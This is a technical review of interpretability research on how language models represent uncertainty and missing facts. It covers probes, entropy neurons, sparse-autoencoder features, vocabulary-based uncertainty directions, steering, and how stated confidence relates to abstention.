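Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between two answers when the name is blocked. The divergence is 0.10 nats if the model gave one of those answers a probability of 0.9 before the blocking, but only 0.001 nats if it gave that answer 0.55. An error counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for right answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated, compared with 14% for Mistral 7B.

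In Llama 3 8B, the hidden states at the person's name were about 5% shorter in the middle layers for unassociated errors than for right answers, while for associated errors they were about the same length as for right answers. Less information then reached the last token for unassociated errors. By layer 25 of 32, the last-token states for these errors still had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 to one another, compared with 0.2 among right answers and among associated errors. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Presumably the states stayed similar because they mostly reflected the wording of the prompt, which was the same for every person.

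Fame explains much of this. Among the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among those with the most views, the figures were 34% and 14%. Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of all errors for the least famous people and 29% for the most famous.

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well various predictors separate each class of error from right answers. They trained the probes on 1,000 right answers and 1,000 errors. The AUROCs for Llama 3 8B were:

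| Predictor | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the name's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

For unassociated errors, the best probe is only 0.06 better than a count of page views, which requires no access to the model, so the probe could mostly be detecting how obscure the person is. For associated errors, neither page views nor the answer's probability does better than guessing. The probes do, so the hidden states contain some information about these errors, but too little for a reliable detector.

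Fine-tuning Llama to refuse had similarly uneven results. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors. It also refused 28% of the questions that led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly, so it didn't distinguish between these two groups. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that led to them.

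### How far the labels decide the result

The labels come from blocking attention, so it is no surprise that attention to the name matters more for associated errors than for unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that two interventions not used in the labeling gave the same pattern. Corrupting the hidden states at the name changed the output substantially for right answers and associated errors, and much less for unassociated errors, as did corrupting those at the last token.

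This reply is only partly convincing. The name's hidden states influence the output mainly through the attention that the labels measure, so corrupting the states and blocking the attention should largely agree. All three interventions also measure a change in the output, and a confident prediction can change more than one that was already spread out. In the example with two answers, the model that started at 0.9 had a far larger divergence than the one that started at 0.55. The labels therefore partly sort errors by confidence, which would help to explain why the answer's probability detects unassociated errors well and associated errors not at all, regardless of the mechanism that produces them.

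The threshold also makes the division look sharper than it is. Because the threshold is an average over right answers, some right answers must fall below it and would also count as unassociated.

Other results depend less on the labeling method. The length of the hidden states at the name and the number of Wikipedia page views are measured without blocking attention or using the output. The probe on the last token's hidden state provides even stronger evidence. The errors were chosen to resemble right answers in their reliance on the name, but other differences remained, and the probe could have used any it found. It still reached only 0.69. A larger training set or a better probe might improve that score, but 2,000 examples should have been enough to find a clear feature for falsehood if the model had one.

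A cleaner test would sort errors without intervening on the model. If the model's training data is public, researchers could count how often each person's name appears in it near the wrong answer. If the errors with high counts are also hard to detect, that would support Cheang and colleagues' account without relying on their labels.

### Facts that are stored but not retrieved

A model can answer a question wrongly even when it has encoded the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates failures to encode a fact from failures to recall it, in tests of 13 models. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them when they answered directly. Letting the models reason first reduced this to 11–12%. Recall failures accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors, and for an even larger share in stronger models.

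Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for unretrieved answers in the hidden states of eight smaller models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 500 questions and kept those where the first token of the right answer was not the model's top prediction. Then they checked whether that token was "readable" in the middle and later layers, meaning it scored higher there than up to eight decoys, the answers to other questions of the same kind. For a question about a birthplace, the decoys would be other people's birthplaces.

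They scored the tokens in three ways. Applying the unembedding matrix directly to the intermediate states made 23–42% of the failures readable, depending on the model. Correcting the states first with a fitted linear map gave 33–43%, and a trained probe gave 27–31%. A control probe, trained with random candidates labeled as correct, gave 10–15%, about the rate expected from guessing among nine candidates. The readable failures often differed between the three methods, and only 10–16% of all failures were readable by all three.

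A correct answer may be readable from a model's activations even if the model hasn't stored the fact. For example, a model that has never encountered a particular composer may still rank an Italian birthplace above eight places elsewhere because the composer's name is Italian. Ruscio and Thompson treat readability as a fact about a particular decoding method rather than about what the model knows.

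They explain the failures by the margin at the end of the network, the right token's score minus its strongest rival's. If "Sweden" scores 2.2 and "Norway" scores 2.3, the margin is −0.1 and the model writes "Norway". When they raised the final state's component along the right token's direction to a level typical of successful answers, that token came first in 83–92% of failures. A random change of the same size had this effect in at most 0.6%.

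These percentages are easy to over-interpret. The edit supplies the right answer, which the model had failed to produce, and the same edit aimed at a false answer would presumably work too. Readable answers were also slightly harder to recover than unreadable ones with a similar margin, when they should have been easier if the model had been close to producing them. The complete answer was right in only 31–38% of the edited cases, because the model can get the first token of a name right and still finish the name incorrectly.

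Changing the format of a prompt gives better evidence that a fact is stored. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 questions, depending on the model, that the model answered correctly in one format but not in another. They took the last token's hidden state about three-quarters of the way through the layers in the successful run and inserted it into the failing run. The right token then ranked first in 56–89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the state came from a successful run on a different question. Some of the successes may have been lucky guesses, but it is hard to explain all of them that way, so the weights probably contained many of these facts and the model retrieved them only in some formats.

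An earlier version of the paper divided the models into two groups by type of failure. Ruscio and Thompson withdrew that conclusion after finding that their code had normalized the final hidden state twice. The figures here are from the corrected version.

### Three ways to lack a fact

A model that gives a wrong answer may be in one of at least three conditions:

| Condition | Example | Likely state of the subject's features | Likely output |
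|---|---|---|---|
| The fact was never stored | Brenda Johnston's birthplace | Few are active if the subject is obscure, many if it is famous | Spread over many answers, unless the model falls back on a common one |
| The fact is stored but not retrieved | A birthplace that the model gives in one prompt format but not in another | Relevant ones may be active but too weak, or attention may not extract them | A rival answer narrowly or clearly ahead |
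| A wrong association is stored | Obama's birth in Chicago | Many are active, including the misleading one | Concentrated on the wrong answer |

Epistemic uncertainty, as defined using $p^*$, is high in all three conditions because the model assigns too little probability to the right answer. The phrase "missing features" describes some of these conditions better than others.

A model most literally lacks a fact when it never stored anything about an obscure subject. The subject's hidden state gains few attributes and is slightly shorter than usual, and features for unfamiliar names become active. These signs all concern the subject as a whole. If a model has stored a hundred facts about Lake Vänern but not its depth, neither the length of the hidden state nor a familiarity feature is likely to reveal the gap.

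The feature-gap account compares a network with the same network under a better prompt. It fits best when the model has stored a fact but fails to retrieve it, because a better prompt can then bring the fact out without stating it. Ruscio and Thompson make a small-scale version of this comparison with pairs of prompts, and their transfers show that the difference between two hidden states can contain the missing answer. If the model never stored the fact, no such difference exists unless the prompt supplies the fact.

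When the model has stored a wrong association, a feature is too strong rather than missing. The account allows for this, since a feature gap can be negative, but the excess can be detected only by comparing the actual model with the ideal one. Within the actual model, an association between Obama and Chicago looks much the same whether it produces a true statement or a false one.

The conditions can also occur together. Nearly every large model has stored that Obama was born in Honolulu, so one that answers "Chicago" has failed to retrieve a stored fact and followed a misleading association. Rewording the prompt might correct this error. If the training text had only ever placed his birth in Chicago, the model would be just as confident, but rewording the prompt would not correct its answer.

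## Finding and altering uncertainty features

A language model can become more or less confident without changing which answer it ranks highest. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, traced this ability partly to a few "entropy neurons" in the last layer of GPT-2, Llama 2 and several other models. A neuron here is one unit of a feed-forward layer. It adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by the neuron's activation.

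Entropy neurons add vectors that the unembedding matrix almost ignores, so they barely change any token's score directly. But these vectors make the hidden state longer, and the model divides the hidden state by its size before computing the scores, so all the scores shrink together. In the Vänern example, "Sweden", "Norway" and "Finland" have scores of 2.303, 2.197 and 0. Halving the scores changes the probabilities from 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 to 0.44, 0.42 and 0.14. Entropy rises from 0.856 to 1.00 nats, and "Sweden" is still the most likely token.

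The strongest of these neurons in the smallest GPT-2 model acts as a hedge, making correct predictions slightly worse but preventing very large losses on confident wrong ones. It matters most when a passage repeats itself and the model becomes nearly sure of the next token. Holding the neuron at its average level from before the repetition then lowered entropy by up to 70%. The neuron is responding to the repetition in this case, so its activity isn't a sign that the model lacks knowledge.

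### Sorting features by confidence and correctness

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for separate features for doubt and for error. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using half to find features and half to test them. For each question they computed the entropy over the four answer letters. They called the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy confident and the quarter with the highest entropy uncertain, and set the rest aside. This gave four groups:

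| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A | B |
| Uncertain | C | D |

They then passed the hidden states at the last token through published sparse autoencoders. They counted a feature as an uncertainty feature if it was more active in C than in A, since the answers in both groups are right and only the confidence differs. They counted it as an incorrectness feature if it was more active in B than in A. They called features that met both conditions "confounded". Neither comparison used group D, where the model is both unsure and wrong, although it is the clearest case of missing knowledge.

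| | Pure uncertainty | Pure incorrectness | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features found in Llama | 700 | 255 | 102 |
| Features found in Gemma | 7,766 | 3,778 | 934 |
| Llama features that kept their label with a looser cutoff | 39% | 7.5% | 90% |

The looser cutoff split the questions at the median entropy, so none were set aside. Most of the pure incorrectness features then became mixed, which suggests that the pure incorrectness category depends on the choice of cutoff. Patel and colleagues also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some probably met the conditions by chance.

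To find out what the features do, researchers set chosen features to zero at the last token and let the model continue. The results differed greatly across the three categories.

Suppressing a single pure uncertainty feature in Llama's last layer lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, and the largest drop in Gemma was 8.7 points. Only some of these features are essential, although Patel and colleagues use that word for the whole group. In Llama, 63 of the 160 features they tested passed a screen for preserving accuracy, and suppressing those 63 together lowered entropy by 0.38 with little change in accuracy. A last-layer feature may also help select the answer letter, so suppressing it could hurt accuracy even if it doesn't represent uncertainty.

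Altering pure incorrectness features barely changed accuracy. Of the 137 tested in Llama, 68% had a near-zero effect, and the average change was −0.03 points. A classifier that used only these features predicted errors barely better than chance. The features seem to correlate weakly with errors without being used by the model, at least in multiple-choice tests.

For the mixed features, Patel and colleagues first kept only those that, when suppressed individually, reduced entropy without lowering accuracy. In Llama, 55 of 102 remained. Suppressing all 55 on the held-out questions raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut entropy by 75%, from 0.824 to 0.205. In Gemma, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points and entropy fell by about half. Suppressing random features had almost no effect on accuracy or entropy.

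### Less entropy without more knowledge

Suppressing the features removed most of Llama's uncertainty but corrected very few of its errors, which left it overconfident. A model that is right 63% of the time, and whose probabilities match its accuracy, must have an average entropy of at least 0.51 nats. It would reach this minimum if it were certain on 26% of the questions and split evenly between two options on the other 74%, getting half of those right. The altered model's average entropy is far lower, at 0.205 nats.

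A second result supports this. When Patel and colleagues chose mixed features only by whether suppressing them lowered entropy, suppressing them jointly cut entropy by 0.60, almost as much as before, but accuracy fell by 10.8 points because probability had moved to wrong answers. A fall in entropy of about 0.6 can therefore accompany either a small gain in accuracy or a large loss.

The design also leaves the meaning of "uncertainty" unclear. MMLU questions are supposed to have one right answer each, so all uncertainty about them is epistemic. The uncertain group has high epistemic uncertainty, but the confident wrong group has even more, like the model that is nearly certain of "Finland". The two axes separate doubt from confident error, which both count as epistemic uncertainty under the definition based on $p^*$. Without questions that have several right answers, the experiment can't show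 whether the "pure uncertainty" features would also respond when a model spreads its probability over several right answers.

Some mixed features predict errors. A classifier using just three of them, from layer 18 of Llama's 32 layers, predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.787. The entropy of the output alone did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.805, but it can be computed only after the final layer.

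Such compact predictors may be unusual. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) examined 24,576 autoencoder features in GPT-2 and found that no single feature explained as much as 6% of the variance in correctness, while linear probes on the whole hidden state explained more than 35%. The choice of layer may explain part of the gap, because the autoencoder was trained on layer 6 and probes worked best at layer 11. Still, information about errors seems to be spread over many features in that model, so looking for one "uncertainty feature" could miss most of it.

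### Directions built from words of doubt

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, avoid correctness labels altogether. They define uncertainty through vocabulary, using a tool called the J-lens that other researchers had published a few months earlier. It starts from a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in the final hidden states changes when a number in an earlier hidden state changes slightly. Averaging this matrix over many ordinary prompts gives $\bar J$. For any vocabulary word $a$, the vector

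$$g_a = (W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,\bar J)^\top e_a$$

is then a direction at the earlier layer. Here $W$ is the unembedding matrix, $\gamma$ holds fixed weights from the final rescaling, and $e_a$ selects the word. Pushing a hidden state along $g_a$ tends to make the model more likely to write $a$, either immediately or later in the text.

The rest of the method has six steps:

1. Take published lists of 61 words that express doubt and 348 that express certainty. Use a separate language model to sort each list into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.
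2. Compute $g_a$ for every word. In each category, average the directions for the doubt words and subtract the average for the certainty words.
3. Adjust the four resulting directions so that they are perpendicular to one another.
4. Project a token's hidden state onto them, which gives four numbers $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$.
5. Combine the four numbers into one reading, $A$.
6. Take $A$ at the marker where the model finishes its reasoning, and multiply it by the average entropy of the reasoning tokens.

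For ambiguity, the doubt words include "ambiguous" and "unclear", and for incompleteness "unknown" and "undetermined". Certainty words include "doubtless" and "unquestionably".

The formula for the fifth step is

$$A = \sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{4} \ln^2\!\left(1 + e^{\,2\alpha_c/\|\alpha\|}\right)}$$

The exponential and logarithm make every term positive, so a lean toward certainty in one category can't cancel a lean toward doubt in another. $A$ is 2.63 if the hidden state leans equally toward doubt in all four categories, and 0.63 if it leans equally toward certainty in all four. Because of the division by $\|\alpha\|$, a faint lean and a strong one give the same value, so $A$ records only the balance among the four features.

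### Whether the four categories are the model's own

A researcher who builds directions from word lists may be imposing categories that the model doesn't have. To check this, Braun and colleagues wrote 12 pairs of prompts for each category. One prompt in each pair created the problem without naming it, and the other removed it. For example, one prompt says that a morning van holds 40 crates, an evening van holds 64, and "it" was loaded to three quarters of capacity, while the other says which van was loaded. They averaged the differences in hidden states across the pairs and used the J-lens to find the words that best matched the result. In Qwen3.5, "ambiguous" ranked second and "ambiguity" fifth out of about 248,000 tokens.

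The pairs for incompleteness included a shipping problem in which nobody had recorded one of the charges. The words that best matched the incompleteness direction meant "cannot" and "unable", and were mostly in Chinese and Russian, although the prompts were in English. The model evidently connects its representation of these situations to suitable words. But the directions for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence had cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.65 with one another, so they have much in common.

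The question doesn't give the charge, and even a perfect predictor couldn't supply it, so the uncertainty is aleatoric by the definition based on $p^*$ and doesn't come from a fact the model failed to learn. The same is true of the ambiguous "it". A direction that responds to such prompts might also respond when the model can't recall where Vänern is, but that would need a separate test.

Braun and colleagues tested the specificity of their emotion directions, which they built in the same way as the uncertainty directions. Among comments that people had labeled as negative, the fear direction distinguished the fearful ones with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for a direction for general negative feeling. For the four kinds of uncertainty, they give only single worked answers. In one, the model answers whether Hamlet was left-handed and whether he loved Ophelia, and the reading moves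 from incompleteness through ambiguity and conflicting evidence to general uncertainty. These examples are suggestive, but they don't show how often the readings match the actual source of uncertainty.

### How much of the score is answer length

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they tend to write more when they get a question wrong. Length alone is therefore a good predictor of errors. Braun and colleagues tested their score on Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1, with questions from three difficult exam collections and TriviaQA. They also repeated the comparison among answers of similar length, by sorting the answers into ten groups by number of tokens, computing the AUROC within each group and averaging. The results, averaged over models and datasets, are in percent, so guessing gives 50:

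| Method | All answers | Answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| U-Space score ($A$ times entropy) | 71.1 | 69.2 |
| $A$ alone | 71.0 | 66.9 |
| Average entropy | 67.3 | 65.9 |
| Feature-gap baseline | 68.8 | 63.3 |
| Disagreement after adding noise to the weights | 69.6 | 60.2 |
| Answer length | 68.6 | 52.4 |

Before length matching, the U-Space score beats a simple token count by only 2.5 points, and on Magistral the count does better (67.8 against 65.7). After length matching, the count is nearly useless, while the U-Space score loses just 1.8 points, so it mostly detects something other than length.

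The feature-gap baseline uses only the honesty direction, one of three features in the method that Bakman and colleagues proposed. The other two require a supplied document, which these questions don't have. The baseline's loss of 5.5 points shows that the honesty direction partly tracked length, but it provides little evidence about the full method and even less about the theory behind it.

Apart from length itself, disagreement after adding noise to the weights had the largest loss. Of the measures in the table, it is the closest to mutual information. It sums a contribution from every token, so it grows as an answer gets longer.

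Two further checks make it less likely that the U-Space score merely reflects doubt words or the length of the reasoning. The number of doubt words in the model's reasoning predicted errors poorly, and the score worked just as well on the 77% of Gemma's answers whose reasoning contained none. Braun and colleagues also kept the question and answer fixed and filled the reasoning with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on). The reading $A$ changed modestly and then leveled off. However, average entropy fell toward the low value typical of counting, and since the full score is $A$ multiplied by average entropy, padding would presumably distort it.

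Hidden states contain more information about errors than these four directions capture. Linear probes that Braun and colleagues trained on right and wrong answers scored 72 to 77 on new questions from the same dataset, with lengths matched. On other datasets they scored only 59 to 64, below the U-Space score. This drop fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that such probes transfer poorly between unlike tasks. The vocabulary directions may detect a weaker but more general signal.

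### Steering toward hesitation

Braun and colleagues also added the directions to Qwen3.5's hidden states, one category at a time:

$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda\,\|h\|\,u_c$$

Here $u_c$ is the direction for category $c$, and $\lambda$ sets the dose as a fraction of the hidden state's length. Doses ranged from 0.03 to 0.17 and were applied at 23 consecutive layers, so the total push was larger than the dose at any one layer. Some runs steered the model only while it processed the question, and others steered it during 50 tokens of its reasoning. The model's output became hesitant and less confident even on simple questions.

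This is causal evidence that the directions shape behavior, as they claim. But they built each direction to raise the probability of words like "doubtful" and lower that of words like "doubtless", so adding it would produce some doubtful wording whether or not the model has any internal state of uncertainty. They also show only example answers at increasing doses, and don't count how often the model's final answer changed.

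Steering also can't erase a fact from the model's weights. A model steered to hesitate over an easy question would still answer it without the added vector. At most, steering produces a false signal of ignorance. To show that this signal affects more than the wording of answers, an experimenter would need to find other effects. The features for unfamiliar names had such an effect, since adding one reduced the model's attention to a name. For U-Space, one could require one-word answers, which leave no room for hedging, and measure whether steering lowers the probability of the right word more than adding a random vector of the same size does.

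*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) gives some evidence that steering does more than add hedges everywhere. The study boosted 20 uncertainty features in Qwen3-4B, a small model, while the model responded to items about probable and improbable events. For probable events, a few answers moved from somewhat certain to somewhat uncertain, and stronger boosts made no further difference. For improbable events, the shift grew with the boost, and some answers became very uncertain. If steering only added hedges everywhere, it should have affected both kinds of item more equally. However, the features may only amplify doubtful phrasing that was already likely.

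In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of wording by having Gemma 3 27B answer four-option factual questions with a number, with "5" for declining. They built a steering direction by contrasting 25 questions on which the model was much more confident in its best option than in declining with 25 on which the margin was small. The model answered all 50 correctly, so the direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. On 500 other questions, the model declined 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence.

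This is better evidence than hesitant prose, because the model declines by writing "5", which takes no doubtful words. But the margin includes the model's confidence in declining, so the direction may represent readiness to decline rather than doubt about the answer. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from declining to the real options. This figure is hard to interpret because the proposed cause is almost the same as the outcome. The model picks the most probable number, so it declines exactly when "5" is more probable than every real option.

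When pushed toward high confidence, the model answered many more questions, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

### Stated confidence and output probabilities

A model's uncertainty can appear in the spread of its output distribution or in what it writes about its own confidence, and the two often disagree. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) compared the doubt expressed in Llama 3.1's answers with semantic entropy and linked confident false answers to mismatches between them. Mismatches in the other direction can be harmless. If all ten sampled answers are "I don't know", they share one meaning, so the semantic entropy is zero even though the model has expressed as much doubt as it can.

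In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated where a model's stated confidence comes from. Gemma 3 27B answered a trivia question in a few words and then rated its confidence. The rating depended strongly on the hidden state at the line break just after the answer, which the model computes before it reads the request for a rating. When the researchers replaced this state with one from a question on which the model had low confidence, the rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The researchers checked the answers and found no words like "maybe" or "probably", so hedging can't explain the result.

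The state at the line break also contains more than a summary of the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the hidden state explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. But stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well (AUROC 0.71) than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens did (0.75). Much of the additional variance may therefore reflect how the model rates answers rather than whether it knows them.

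*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) used linear probes on Qwen-2.5-7B to predict the model's stated confidence ($R^2$ of 0.85) and its accuracy ($R^2$ of 0.55). The two probe directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, so pushing a hidden state along the confidence direction would leave the accuracy reading nearly unchanged. The two readings can still be correlated if the hidden states vary along both directions at once.

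*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared how well stated confidence and calibrated output probabilities predict whether the model's answer is right and whether the model later declines the question when it has that option. Stated confidence predicted declining substantially better than it predicted correctness, while calibrated output probabilities showed no comparable difference. Stated confidence therefore seems to partly reflect what the model is disposed to do.

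The most useful signal depends on the type of error. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that stated uncertainty worked best for answers that openly express doubt. For made-up answers with no visible sign of doubt, the study found that only hidden states helped meaningfully in reducing errors.

### Declining to answer

If a model declined mainly when it didn't know the answer, the answers it still gave should be much more accurate. In the abstention experiments of Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 637 of 1,000 questions correctly when it had to answer. When it was allowed to decline, it declined 566, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, only 5.4 points higher than before. Its correct answers fell to 300, less than half the original number. The prompt encouraged declining by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

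GPT-4o's calibrated output probability and the confidence it stated in words each helped to predict when it would decline to answer. Across the four models tested, the two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence was worse than output probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it improved the prediction of declining in every model. Kumaran and colleagues then looked in Gemma's hidden states for information about correctness that might also affect the decision. A probe applied just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, and the information it detected beyond the two confidence measures did not help to predict declining (0.51). The model seems to decline when its confidence is low, whatever the reason, and not because it detects that it is about to be wrong.

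Patel and colleagues' results show the opposite mismatch, in which usable information is present but the model makes little use of it. When they added "I don't know" as a fifth option, Llama chose it for 619 of 7,021 questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 63.7%. When their three-feature classifier was set to reject a similar number (728), accuracy on the rest was 66.0%. If the extra option didn't change Llama's other answers, Llama would have correctly answered about 44% of the questions it declined, compared with 27% of those the classifier rejected.
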